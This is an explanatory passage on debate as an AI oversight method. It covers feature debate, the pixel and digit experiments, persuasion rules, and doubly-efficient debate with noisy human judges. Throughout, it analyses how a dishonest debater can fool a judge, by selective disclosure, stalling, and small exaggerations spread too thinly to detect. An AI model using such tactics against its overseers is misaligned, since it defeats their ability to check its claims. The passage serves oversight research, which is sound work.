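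### Evidence that counts only in combination

Double counting makes the total too large. In other cases, lines have no value separately and settle the question together.

Suppose that someone who knows the answer to a yes-or-no question tosses a coin and writes "heads" or "tails" on a card. On a second card they write the same word if the answer is yes and the opposite word if it is no. Whatever the answer is, each card has a 50% chance of reading "heads", so its Bayes factor is ½ ÷ ½ = 1 and its weight is zero. But anyone who reads both cards can tell the answer by checking whether the words match.

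Alice can list both cards, correctly give each a weight of zero, and wrongly conclude that the odds haven't changed. Examining either card alone won't reveal the mistake. The chain rule gives the right result because it weighs the second card given the first, and the second card is decisive once the first is known. But the final claim is then about both cards.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), which also uses the additive formula to model some debates, describes a version with any number of random bits. The question is whether the number of ones is odd. Judges who know that the bits are random stay at 50% until they see the last one, because that bit is as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged.

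Alice's rule of adding weights fails here because it treats each bit as separate evidence. If everyone accepts at the start that the question is whether the number of ones is odd, the debaters can still settle it by halving, which follows a single path.

Real evidence can behave similarly. Good discusses an argument by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that courts should not admit evidence that a husband battered his wife, because batterers seldom murder their wives. A history of battery alone does leave murder improbable, but the court already knows that somebody murdered the wife. Using Dershowitz's own statistics, Good calculated that if a husband had battered his wife about once a year, the odds of his guilt would be about 10 to 1 before any other evidence. A judge who considered the battery without the murder would misjudge the battery's value as evidence.

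Alice can enter such a combination as one line. "The two cards match" is as easy to check as any single card. Finding the combination is the hard part, because a thousand documents contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. If Alice leaves out a decisive pair, Bob has to find it himself.

### What Bob can challenge

In all these cases, Alice's entries are accurate, but adding them together is a mistake. If Bob can dispute only the entries, he loses. So the summary must include a separate claim that the lines of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, and Bob must be able to choose to zoom in on that claim.

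Challenging a claim that lines of evidence are independent works well when there is a short proof that they are not. For example, Alice says that five reports rest on five separate sources. Bob replies that the second and fourth both take their story from the same press release, and he names the paragraphs. The judge then only has to read those paragraphs and check whether they quote the release.

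Somebody also has to carry the burden of proof. If Alice must show that her lines are independent, even an honest Alice may be unable to do it. Five reports make ten pairs, and checking every pair wouldn't show that all five are independent together. If you toss two fair coins and write on a card whether they match, no one of these three facts tells you anything about another, but any two determine the third.

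The alternative is to assume independence until someone gives a reason to doubt it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explores such a default for mathematics. The aim is a program that, unlike a proof checker, always gives a best guess about a statement based on the arguments supplied so far. Given a suitable argument, the program should rate the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as almost certainly true. It should revise that rating only when another argument undermines one of the independence assumptions and suggests a different estimate.

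That default would require Bob to say what connects the lines and how much that connection changes the total. He might do this by naming a rival explanation. *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* (Schupbach, 2015) outlines an alternative to the probabilistic approach, based on the philosopher Paul Horwich's "eliminative" account, in which varied evidence is valuable because it rules out competing hypotheses. On that view, Bob could object to nine favourable trials by saying that all nine left out the patients who dropped out, which would make a useless drug look good. This can be checked against each trial's patient numbers.

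But the default favours a dishonest Alice when the dependence is real but has no short proof. Nine research teams that have never met may still share textbooks, measuring instruments, ideas about which patients to enrol and a preference for publishing good news. None of these is a common source that Bob can point to, and the link between any two trials may be slight.

Many slight links can matter a great deal. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. Their average is then as precise as the average of

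n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred trials are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of trials is ever worth more than ten. If each of the hundred gave the same result, worth 1 deciban by itself, adding the weights would multiply the odds by ten billion. The right factor is about 8.

Bob may know that the trials' errors are correlated and still be unable to show the judge. The trials themselves may not reveal the correlation, because results that share an error agree with one another just as accurate results do. He could point to earlier questions on which similar trials agreed and later turned out to be wrong. The debaters can check how often that happened by halving, because it is an average. Whether the nine teams resemble the earlier ones closely enough for the same correlation to apply is a judgment that no single trial will settle.

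## Debates in which evidence is revealed piece by piece

In the debates described so far, Alice states a conclusion with a breakdown and Bob attacks some part of it. People rarely argue this way. In a courtroom or a televised debate, each side brings up facts that help its case until time runs out, without having to commit to a summary, and the judge decides based on those facts. Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical model of this kind of argument, called feature debate, and used it to work out how far the judge's conclusion can be from the truth.

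### How feature debate works

A world in the model is a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a quantity that depends on those facts and also lies between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a drug works. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice and Bob see the question and all the facts.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. A coin toss decides who speaks first. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has had N turns.
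4. The judge works out the expected answer given the facts on the table.
5. Alice's reward is the distance between Bob's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between her own answer and that belief. Bob's reward is the opposite.

The judge can check any one fact, so a debater who lied about a fact would lose as soon as the opponent pointed it out. Kovařík and Carey therefore consider only true statements. Their judge knows how probable every possible world is and updates correctly on each fact. Its one weakness is that it treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance, when the debaters picked them.

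The debater who gave the higher answer wants to push the judge's belief up, and the other wants to push it down. Speaking last never hurts, so with perfect play the belief ends at a low point if the debater pushing down speaks last, and at a high point if the debater pushing up does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers to give in step 2 are exactly those between these two points. If the truth lies far outside that range, a debater who states it loses on average.

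### One strong fact and twelve weak ones

Feature debate is simplest when the facts are conditionally independent, because the judge can then add their weights. Kovařík and Carey think independence is often a reasonable approximation, for example when someone weighs the pros and cons of buying a car.

Suppose the odds that a drug works start out even. One large trial supports it with a weight of 2, and twelve small trials each count against it with a weight of 0.5. Each weight is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a trial changes the odds, so the large trial multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and each small trial divides them by about 1.6. The total for all thirteen trials is 2 − 6 = −4, which makes the probability that the drug works about 2%.

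Alice argues for the drug and Bob argues against it. Each does best by revealing the strongest evidence available, so Alice shows the large trial and then has to fill her remaining turns with irrelevant facts. Bob shows one small trial per turn.

| Turns each | Weight shown for the drug | Weight shown against | Weight Bob has left | Judge's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 82% |
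| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2% |

The judge hears only true evidence and adds it up correctly, but after each debater has taken two turns, the judge believes that a drug with a 2% chance of working has a 73% chance. The order of speaking makes no difference here, so the low point and the high point are the same, and the only best answer for a debater to give is 73%. If Bob says 2% at the start and Alice says 73%, Alice wins. Training with this game would teach both debaters to say 73%.

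For independent evidence in general, the error in log-odds is the total weight of the evidence Alice has not shown minus the total weight of the evidence Bob has not shown. A short debate is accurate if these two totals happen to be equal, and it favours the side with a few strong points over the side with many weak ones.

If both sides play their strongest items first, the judge can put a limit on this error. Suppose the judge knows that only thirteen facts bear on the question. After two turns each, three have been revealed and none of the other ten can weigh more than 0.5, so the true total is at most 5 away from the judge's. This limit isn't much help, because it allows any probability from 2% to almost 100%. The same reasoning is more useful for saving time, since the judge can stop the debate once the losing side's remaining turns can't move the judge's belief past the midpoint between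 the two answers.

### How many turns are enough

If the answer depends on at most N facts, a debate in which each debater has N turns always favours the truth, because either debater could reveal all the relevant facts alone. This is reassuring only when there are few enough facts for the judge to hear them all. If the answer depends on even N+1 facts, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for these debates.

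When a claim requires many things to all be true, the judge may doubt it even though it is correct. Suppose each of ten doors is left unlocked one night in a hundred, independently of the others. Last night all ten were unlocked, and Alice says so. With nine turns she can show that nine were unlocked, but the judge still gives the tenth only a 1% chance of having been unlocked. Bob doesn't have to argue against her as long as he avoids mentioning the tenth door. If unlocked doors were rarer still, the judge's belief in Alice's claim could be arbitrarily close to zero.

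Suppose a debate is about parity, meaning whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the bits are random, the judge stays at 50% until the last bit appears. The best answer for both debaters is therefore "50%" if neither can reveal all the bits alone, even though that is never the truth. Now suppose there are ten bits, each with a 1% chance of being a one, and all ten happen to be ones. The judge starts by giving "odd" a 9% chance. As the debaters reveal one bit after another, that probability goes to 92%, then 7%, then 93%. The judge is confident every time, and whoever speaks last wins. A well-informed judge would almost never meet such an improbable case, but Kovařík and Carey note that these swings could become normal for a judge with mistaken starting beliefs.

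Bob can stall by revealing an unlikely problem, such as that the laboratory behind Alice's main trial had lost its licence. The judge's belief in her answer drops to zero, and Alice has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix, that the laboratory got its licence back before the trial began. If Bob has enough of these problems, or if each one takes several turns to answer, Alice runs out of time before she has made her case.

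In the door and parity examples, changing one fact is enough to flip the answer. Li and colleagues measure this kind of fragility with a single number.

Short debates are more accurate if later facts matter less. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which a turn reveals only part of a fact, halving the range in which its value can lie. They assume that the first fact can change the answer by at most half a point on the scale from 0 to 1, the next by a quarter, the next by an eighth and so on. After each debater has had N turns, the error is at most 1 divided by 2 to the power √N, with the square root rounded down. That is about 3 percentage points after 25 turns and 0.1 after 100. Either debater can guarantee this alone by giving the broad outlines of the most important facts first. The exact weights aren't important, but the judge must know in advance that the facts matter less and less.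 In the drug example they don't, because the twelfth small trial counts as much as the first.

### A test for failing debates

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the order of speaking matters. Suppose perfect debaters would bring the judge to 70% if Alice spoke last and to 20% if Bob did. Every answer between 20% and 70% is then equally good for the debaters, so wherever the truth lies, some of those answers are at least 25 points from it. In the example with ten rare bits, this range covers almost the whole scale.

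But a small gap doesn't show that a debate is working. With independent evidence the gap is exactly zero, so the debate over the drug passes the test even though the judge is 71 points off. The test can detect pieces of evidence that keep reversing the judge's opinion, but not a large amount of weak evidence that nobody had time to show.

### Pixels and digits

The experiment with handwritten digits in the 2018 paper was an early test of this kind of debate, with pixels as the facts. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small image classifier, to recognise digits from four or six bright pixels chosen at random. Like the judge in feature debate, it could not allow for debaters choosing their pixels to persuade. The honest player, who argued for the right digit, and the liar both searched thousands of possible continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the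 search. The results therefore show roughly what near-perfect debaters can achieve, rather than what training would produce.

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two ways. In one, the liar named a digit at the start and won only if the judge preferred that digit to the right one. In the other, the liar didn't commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The table gives the percentage of images on which the honest player won.

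| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | First to move | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Averaged over the two orders of play, the honest player won on 74.4% of images in the six-pixel game when the liar did not commit to a digit and 88.9% when it did. With four pixels, the averages were 59.7% and 85.2%. The committed liar did worse even though the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. Without a commitment, the liar could hint at a 3, then switch to a 5 if the honest player's pixels ruled out the 3.

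Commitment also greatly reduced the advantage of moving last. With six pixels, the honest player did 14 points better by moving last if the liar was not committed, but only 3 points better if the liar was. This fits Kovařík and Carey's test, since the version with the smaller gap was also more accurate.

Most of the lies that still worked involved the digits 8 and 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues put this down to the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 is a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player wasn't allowed to show one. The rule therefore put claims that depend on something being absent at a disadvantage.

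The debaters in this experiment helped the judge by showing it parts of an image it couldn't otherwise see. Debate helps less when judges can already see the evidence. Elasky and colleagues summarise later work in which debate could beat a single AI adviser when the judge had no access to the text under discussion, but the gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

### What a claim adds to a fact

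Irving and colleagues also designed a game in which people can say much more than which digit they are committing to. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge doesn't see. The debaters can say anything they like and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate.

Alice and Bob debate whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Alice, arguing for the cat, says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each answer commits Bob to claims about more of the picture, until the two disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally, not as a formal experiment, and found lying extremely difficult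 as long as the debaters knew how to play.

One pixel can decide a whole picture because the debaters have tied so many other claims to it. In feature debate nobody makes claims like these, so the judge learns only what the revealed facts show by themselves. If debaters can make claims about many facts at once and challenge each other's, all three kinds of hard question become manageable:

- Alice says that all ten doors were unlocked. Bob has to name one that was locked, and the judge checks that door.
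- The debaters settle whether the number of ones is odd by halving the list, as with any other sum.
- Bob lists twenty problems. Alice says that every one of them has a fix, and Bob has to pick one that doesn't.

The twelve small trials also stop being a problem, because Bob can say in one turn that twelve trials each count against the drug with a weight of 0.5. Alice may dispute any of them, but he has described them all correctly. If Alice instead presents a summary containing only the large trial, Bob can name a trial she left out.

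Kovařík and Carey think high-level claims and commitments are probably critical to the success of debate. They left these out of their model to study each problem in the simplest setting, and suggested modelling claims as statements about a network of linked probabilities. They warned that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

### Judges who allow for selection

A judge could also recover some of the lost information by considering why a debater chose each fact. In the drug example, Alice uses her second turn to present an irrelevant fact. The judge in the model learns nothing from this, but a shrewder judge would conclude that she had run out of good evidence.

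Economists have studied how well a judge can decide in this way. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly coincided with rising or falling productivity. Of the 40 increases, 32 coincided with one and 8 with the other. Two economists argue for opposite sides, and each presents four examples, which the politician verifies. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from counting them.

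Heckett and Conitzer solve this by setting an arbitrary test that is easier to pass for someone with more examples to choose from. The politician might announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. More systematically, the politician could put every possible set of four examples in a random order for each economist and let the higher-ranked set win. The economist with 32 examples has 35,960 sets of four to choose from, and the one with 8 has only 70, so the wrong economist has the best set about 0.2% of the time. If the economists also know each other's examples, a more elaborate rule makes the politician right at least 99.99% of the time.

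This rule depends only on how many examples each side has, not on how strong they are. If Alice's large trial had a weight of 10, the drug would almost certainly work, but the rule would still tend to favour Bob because his twelve small trials give him more to choose from.

A judge who knows that a speaker chooses which fact to reveal still can't assume that it is her best one. In *Selected Facts*, a speaker wants a listener to accept a proposal, and the listener wants to accept only if its aspects are good enough on average. In the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, she does not always reveal her strongest fact.

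### Five aspects and two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), a judge must decide between Alice and Bob based on five equally important aspects, each of which favours one of them. The judge wants to side with whoever has at least three. The debaters know which way every aspect falls, but each may mention only aspects in their own favour, and the judge has time for just two arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the wrong decision in the fewest of the 32 possible cases.

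If Alice alone speaks and wins by showing any two aspects in her favour, the judge is wrong in the 10 cases where she has exactly two. It's better to sort the aspects into the groups 1–2–3 and 4–5 and require both of hers to come from the same group, which leaves 4 mistakes. If Alice and Bob each make one argument at the same time, the minimum is 5. The best method is for Alice to speak first and Bob to reply, with this rule:

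| Alice mentions | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The rule makes 3 mistakes. It looks arbitrary, since all the aspects are equally important, but it lets the judge learn from Bob's choice. If Alice mentions aspect 1 and Bob replies with aspect 3, the judge can infer that aspect 2 doesn't favour Bob, because he would have mentioned it. Alice then has at least two aspects to his one, and a 75% chance of having the majority.

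Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already argue like this. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. An opponent has shown that it has declined in Bangkok, and they have time to reply with only one city where it has improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When another group had to reply to Amsterdam instead, 78% chose Brussels. A city's location has no bearing on the question, but replying to Bangkok with Cairo sounds like an admission that education has not improved in Manila either.

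But human judges probably couldn't apply the best rule. Glazer and Rubinstein expected people to use rules they can state in everyday words, such as "answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city". In the debate where Bob replies to Alice, that rule leads to 7 mistakes.

The paper mentions in passing a rule that never produces a mistake. Alice names three aspects that she says are in her favour, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them is in his. If at least three aspects favour Alice, she can name three that Bob can't dispute. If only two or fewer do, any three she names must include one of Bob's. The judge looks at one aspect at most, fewer than in any of the debates where the players can only put forward facts. Unlike in those debates, Alice has to make a claim about three aspects at once, which is a small summary.

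The rule also needs an opponent. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) examines what happens without one. A job applicant reports how well he did in two previous jobs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and he deserves the new job if the scores add up to at least 1. The employer has time to call only one of the previous employers. The best possible rule is to hire him if he names a job and the call confirms that he scored at least two thirds there. If all scores are equally likely, the employer still makes the wrong decision one time in six. A rival who knew the true scores could prevent those mistakes by telling the employer which call to make, because an applicant who doesn't deserve the job has to exaggerate at least one score to seem to deserve it.

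The rule with three named aspects works because each aspect clearly favours one side. Suppose instead that Alice presents three studies that each support her conclusion a little, and Bob points out that one of them is weak. Bob hasn't shown that the study favours his side, and Alice may never have said it was strong.

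## Weak points, stated confidence and uncertain judgments

In competitive debating between people, a team loses marks if it leaves any of its opponents' arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues dropped that convention in 2018 because a short debate has no room to answer every argument, and had one exposed flaw decide the debate instead. Suppose Alice's case rests on four points, each of those on four smaller ones, and so on through four levels, with 256 claims at the bottom. If refuting one claim is enough to win, Bob can reach a false one in four moves. If it only lowers Alice's score, the judge has to find out whether the other 255 can be refuted too.

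Irving and colleagues illustrate why judges might find the rule unnatural by imagining a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one duller one. Even after the opponent shows that the duller point was misleading, the judge may still want to side with the convincing one. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so strong evidence of a lie settles the debate. They thought that weighing the overall strength of both cases could be much harder.

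The rule suits a mathematical proof, where one bad step ruins everything after it. It suits a collection of weak evidence much less well.

### Twenty chances to slip

Suppose Alice honestly summarises twenty studies, and each entry has a 5% chance of containing a slip, such as a misread table. If the slips are independent, the chance that the summary contains none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a single slip loses her the debate, a Bob who finds every slip beats her about 64% of the time, even when her conclusion is right. With a hundred studies, he beats her more than 99% of the time. For a 90% chance of no slips in twenty studies, she would have to cut her rate to about 0.5% per entry.

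Training with this rule would teach Alice to keep her case short. A summary with three entries has no slips 86% of the time, so she does better by resting her conclusion on three studies and saying as little as she can about the other seventeen. That would defeat the purpose of the summary, which was to bring in all the evidence.

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed, a debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of her own argument, or she can challenge it, and the debate may then depend on that objection alone. It is hard to say how much a concession should count against her, and Barnes and colleagues weren't sure either. If it doesn't count at all, Alice can pad her summary and withdraw whatever Bob catches. If it counts heavily, an honest Alice will again lose most of her debates. Barnes and colleagues also pointed out that a debater with only a 10% chance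 of winning has a reason to raise any objection that is more than 10% likely to succeed, so the judge learns little from the mere fact that Bob objects.

### Forgiving honest errors

Irving and colleagues suggested another solution. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, the debaters can state how confident they are in each one, and an opponent can attack a piece only if the debater who presented it overstated their confidence. For example, Alice might say that each study has a 95% chance of holding up. Bob could then no longer win by showing that one study fails, because Alice expected about one in twenty to fail.

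Bob then needs a way to show that 95% is too high, and one failed study isn't enough. If Alice's figure is right, four or more of the twenty studies will fail only 1.6% of the time, so the debaters could agree in advance that four failures count as proof that she was overconfident. Bob names four studies that he says fail, Alice picks the one she thinks she can defend, and the judge examines only that one. If it fails, she loses. The debate still follows a single path, but now Bob makes the summary claim and Alice challenges it.

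This remedy allows Alice up to three false entries, whether they are mistakes or lies, and three may be enough to change the conclusion.

An alternative is to count only errors that would change the conclusion. In the drug example, the judge wants to know whether most trials passed, and Alice claims that six of nine did. Bob would have to name two failing trials among her six, and Alice would choose which of them to defend. An honest Alice who makes one mistake still wins. She loses only if the trials she counted correctly no longer make a majority.

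This seems the better remedy when each entry either passes or fails and everyone knows the margin, meaning how far the evidence lies from the point where the conclusion would flip. The wider the margin, the more errors it allows, and it allows none when the majority rests on one trial. But Bob has more work to do, because he has to find enough errors to overturn the conclusion, which could mean hundreds in a long list. Stated confidence is more useful when people disagree about whether an entry passes.

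American courts have faced a similar choice. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied on experiments with mice and four studies of people. The trial judge excluded their testimony after finding fault with each. The mice were infants that had received massive doses, one group of workers had an increase in cancer deaths that wasn't statistically significant, and another study didn't mention PCBs. The Supreme Court agreed that he could find the studies insufficient, "whether individually or in combination". Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, objected that the trial judge had examined the studies one by one, although the experts had relied on all of them together and had never said any one was enough. In *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the exclusion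 of an expert who had concluded that benzene can cause a type of leukaemia, and left it to the jury to decide whether to believe him. The philosopher Carl Cranor, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, welcomed the ruling and called weighing the evidence together the essence of scientific reasoning. The plaintiffs still lost because, according to Midpage's summary of *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corp*, they had no admissible expert left to testify that benzene had caused this particular illness.

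Bob's objection that "this study doesn't prove that PCBs cause cancer" refutes Alice only if she said that it does. If she has to state how much each study counts, he can't win with it. But the Supreme Court is also right that a study that never mentions PCBs may have no weight at all, in which case it adds nothing when Alice combines it with others.

### Exaggerations too small to notice

Both remedies fail if Alice makes every entry slightly wrong. Suppose she raises each of 1,000 scores by 0.01 before adding them up. The total rises by 10, so if the true total is −6, she can claim 4 and reverse the conclusion. Bob may know exactly what she has done, and he can zoom in on any score, but the judge can't tell whether that score should be 0.52 or 0.51.

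Repeatedly halving the list of n scores still leads Bob to a false one, but that score may be wrong by as little as 1/n of the total error. If the judge can't detect errors smaller than τ, Alice can hide a total error of almost nτ, so the conclusion is safe only if the margin is larger than that.

Honest errors of the same size do much less harm, because they partly cancel out. A thousand errors of 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.3. Alice's errors all point the same way, but you can't tell this from any single score. Claims about averages are also much safer than claims about totals, since raising every score by 0.01 raises the average by only 0.01.

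Barnes and colleagues described a similar trick against a Bob who can only estimate large totals. Alice overstates a count and divides the excess evenly at every split. If she claims 8 too many, each half is 4 too high, each quarter 2 and each eighth 1. Once the excess is down to 1, only one part of each further split can be wrong. With 1,024 parts at the bottom of the tree, a Bob who has to guess at each split reaches a false count less than 1% of the time.

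If Bob knows where the exaggeration is, a more precise judge can help him, and averaging more people's readings makes the judge more precise. If one person's reading of a score is typically off by 0.1, and people's errors are independent, the average of 400 readings is typically off by 0.005. That is precise enough to begin to detect an exaggeration of 0.01. Detecting one half as large takes four times as many readings. Collecting this many readings isn't feasible for every score, but it may be for a single score that Bob chooses.

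### A debate with random answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their doubly-efficient debate around this idea. The name means that neither the judge nor an honest debater has to do an unreasonable amount of work, whereas the 2018 theory gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The honest side's advantage holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

The method treats human judgment as random by putting each question to a randomly chosen person. If three quarters of people would say that a study has a clear flaw, the answer is yes with probability 3/4. An argument is a written procedure of T steps, each of which either follows mechanically from earlier steps or asks a person a yes-or-no question. Alice claims that the whole procedure would end in yes at least two thirds of the time. The theorem assumes that if she is wrong, it would end in yes less than one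 third of the time, so there is no guarantee for cases in between.

At each step, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, given the earlier answers that this step depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the answer to the step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
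4. Bob either accepts Alice's probability, in which case the debate moves to the next step, or stops the debate to dispute it.
5. If he stops, many people answer the disputed question. Bob wins if the share who say yes is too far from Alice's probability, and Alice wins if it is close enough.

If Bob never stops the debate, the answer to the last step decides who wins.

The second step prevents Alice from choosing the random outcomes herself. Suppose she states a probability of 0.75 and supplies 0.62, while Bob supplies 0.85. The sum is 1.47, which becomes 0.47, which is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. If either debater's number is truly random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other picks. To keep the numbers secret, each debater asks a separate copy of its opponent, which hasn't seen the number its own will be added to. Barnes and colleagues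 call this kind of questioning cross-examination, and introduced it to catch debaters who change their story.

This also stops Alice from passing off a hundred heads as a typical result of a hundred coin flips. She can't choose the outcomes and can only lie about the probabilities. If she says a fair coin has a 99% chance of heads, Bob stops the debate and the judge tosses the coin many times.

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, presented a version that he had checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In this version, Bob decides whether to accept the probability before anyone draws the random number, which comes from an outside source. According to the documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the checked proof covers the method's correctness and counts only the questions each participant puts to people, not other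 computation.

### Three quarters of the raters

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a caffeine review, the researcher's plan is to search for studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run specified statistical analyses. Alice carries out the plan and quotes the text of each study to justify how she treats it.

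Alice states a probability of 3/4 that a person would see a clear flaw in one study, and she leaves that study out. Bob stops the debate, and the question goes to human raters. If the share who agree about the flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins the whole debate. She loses if 40% agree or if 95% agree, because the rule penalizes understating her confidence as well as overstating it.

The 2018 suggestion that debaters should state their confidence now has an exact meaning. Alice's stated confidence is the share of people who would agree with her, which the judge can measure. An honest Alice no longer loses because a study divides opinion, since she can say that it does. The random draw then settles whether the study stays in the review. It would stay in for a quarter of runs, so Alice's final claim is about what the review would conclude in most runs, rather than what one perfect version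 of it would conclude.

The raters never establish whether the study really has a flaw. If three quarters of people would wrongly see one, the right answer under these rules is 3/4. In their slides on the method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a problem for future work, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. The method solves a much easier problem, which is random disagreement among raters.

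### How much small errors can matter

Alice can still shade every probability a little, as she did with the thousand scores. The method allows this but requires that the result not depend much on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if changing people's probabilities of saying yes by at most δ, on every question at once, changes the probability of a final yes by less than Kδ. If K is 2 and Alice shades every probability by one percentage point, she shifts the probability of a final yes by less than two points. If K is 50, she could shift it by almost fifty. For a procedure with T steps, K is never more than roughly T.

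In the later version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this condition on the grounds that any estimate of what people would say contains small errors. If those errors can overturn the result, it makes little sense to carry out the procedure accurately. They contrast the average of many yes-or-no answers, which small errors hardly affect, with whether the number of yes answers is odd. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of giving the wrong answer, the average barely moves, but the odd-or-even result is wrong 43% of the time.

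K also determines how many people the judge has to ask. To keep the combined effect of Alice's shading small, the raters must be able to detect misstatements of a size proportional to 1/K. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of ratings, so the judge needs a number of ratings proportional to K². The length of the argument affects this number only through K.

With this number of ratings, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time when her claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time when her claim is false. The 2/5 limit starts from the 1/3 chance that the procedure ends in yes anyway. The proof adds 1/150 for undetected shading, 1/25 for the chance that a large misstatement escapes, and 1/50 for the chance that Bob wrongly stops the debate, bringing the total to exactly 2/5. A majority vote over about 65 independent repeats of the debate would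 favour the honest side roughly 95% of the time.

In the printed protocol, the judge draws 192d² log 100 ratings of a single step, where d is 150K and the logarithm is natural. For K = 1, the smallest case worth considering, that makes 19.9 million ratings. Alice would lose the caffeine debate if the raters' share differed from 75% by a sixth of a percentage point. Nobody would run a study this way, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and they recommend relying on the different constants in the computer-checked version.

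A rough calculation shows that the printed numbers are wasteful. Suppose K is 1 and both debaters know exactly what people would say. Bob stops the debate only if Alice is off by 10 points or more, and she loses if the ratings differ from her figure by 5 points or more. With 400 ratings, an honest Alice survives a needless challenge about 95% of the time. She then wins at least 63% of debates about true claims, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 46% of debates about false ones. That gap is narrower than the theorem's, but more repeats can make up for it.

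### What a majority vote costs

K depends on the combining rule and on how the evidence is distributed. Suppose the rule is a majority of T votes, where each vote is a random person's answer to a yes-or-no question. If opinion is evenly split, the number of yes votes typically varies by about 0.5√T by chance. Raising every probability by δ adds δT yes votes on average, which changes the chance of a yes majority by about 0.8δ√T. So K is about 0.8√T, and K² is about 0.64T. The number of ratings the judge needs then grows in proportion to the number of votes, so the debate saves nothing. This matches the paper's condition for savings, which is that K grows more slowly than √T.

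Alice's opponents are in a different position if 60% of people would say yes to each question. With many votes, a yes majority is almost certain, and shading the probabilities has little effect until it reaches about ten points, when it can reverse the result completely. K is then about 1 divided by the margin of 0.1, so it never gets much above 10, however long the list is.

| Votes | K, even split | K² | K, 60–40 split | K² |
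|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 64 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 6,400 | 8.9 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 640,000 | 9.8 | 97 |

The theorem doesn't cover an exactly even split, because yes then wins only half the time. But with 10,000 votes, yes wins a majority in two thirds of runs if just 50.2% of people say yes, and K is still above 70 at that split.

The table leaves out the constant that multiplies K². At 400 ratings for K = 1, a 60–40 split requires almost 40,000 ratings, so the method saves work only on lists longer than that. For a plain vote, the judge could more simply sample votes at random, without debaters. At a 60–40 split, a random sample of 101 votes gives the right majority about 98% of the time.

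The method is more useful when checking a random sample isn't enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a law or a contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A judge who read a few randomly chosen passages would probably miss one, but Bob can point to it.

The theorem for noisy judgments doesn't fit this example well, though. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and everyone would approve each one. A randomly chosen person judges each clause, and the contract passes only if all 1,000 judgments are yes. If each person's chance of approving a clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance of passing falls to 37%. K is about 1,000 here, so the judge would need around a million times as many ratings as for K = 1.

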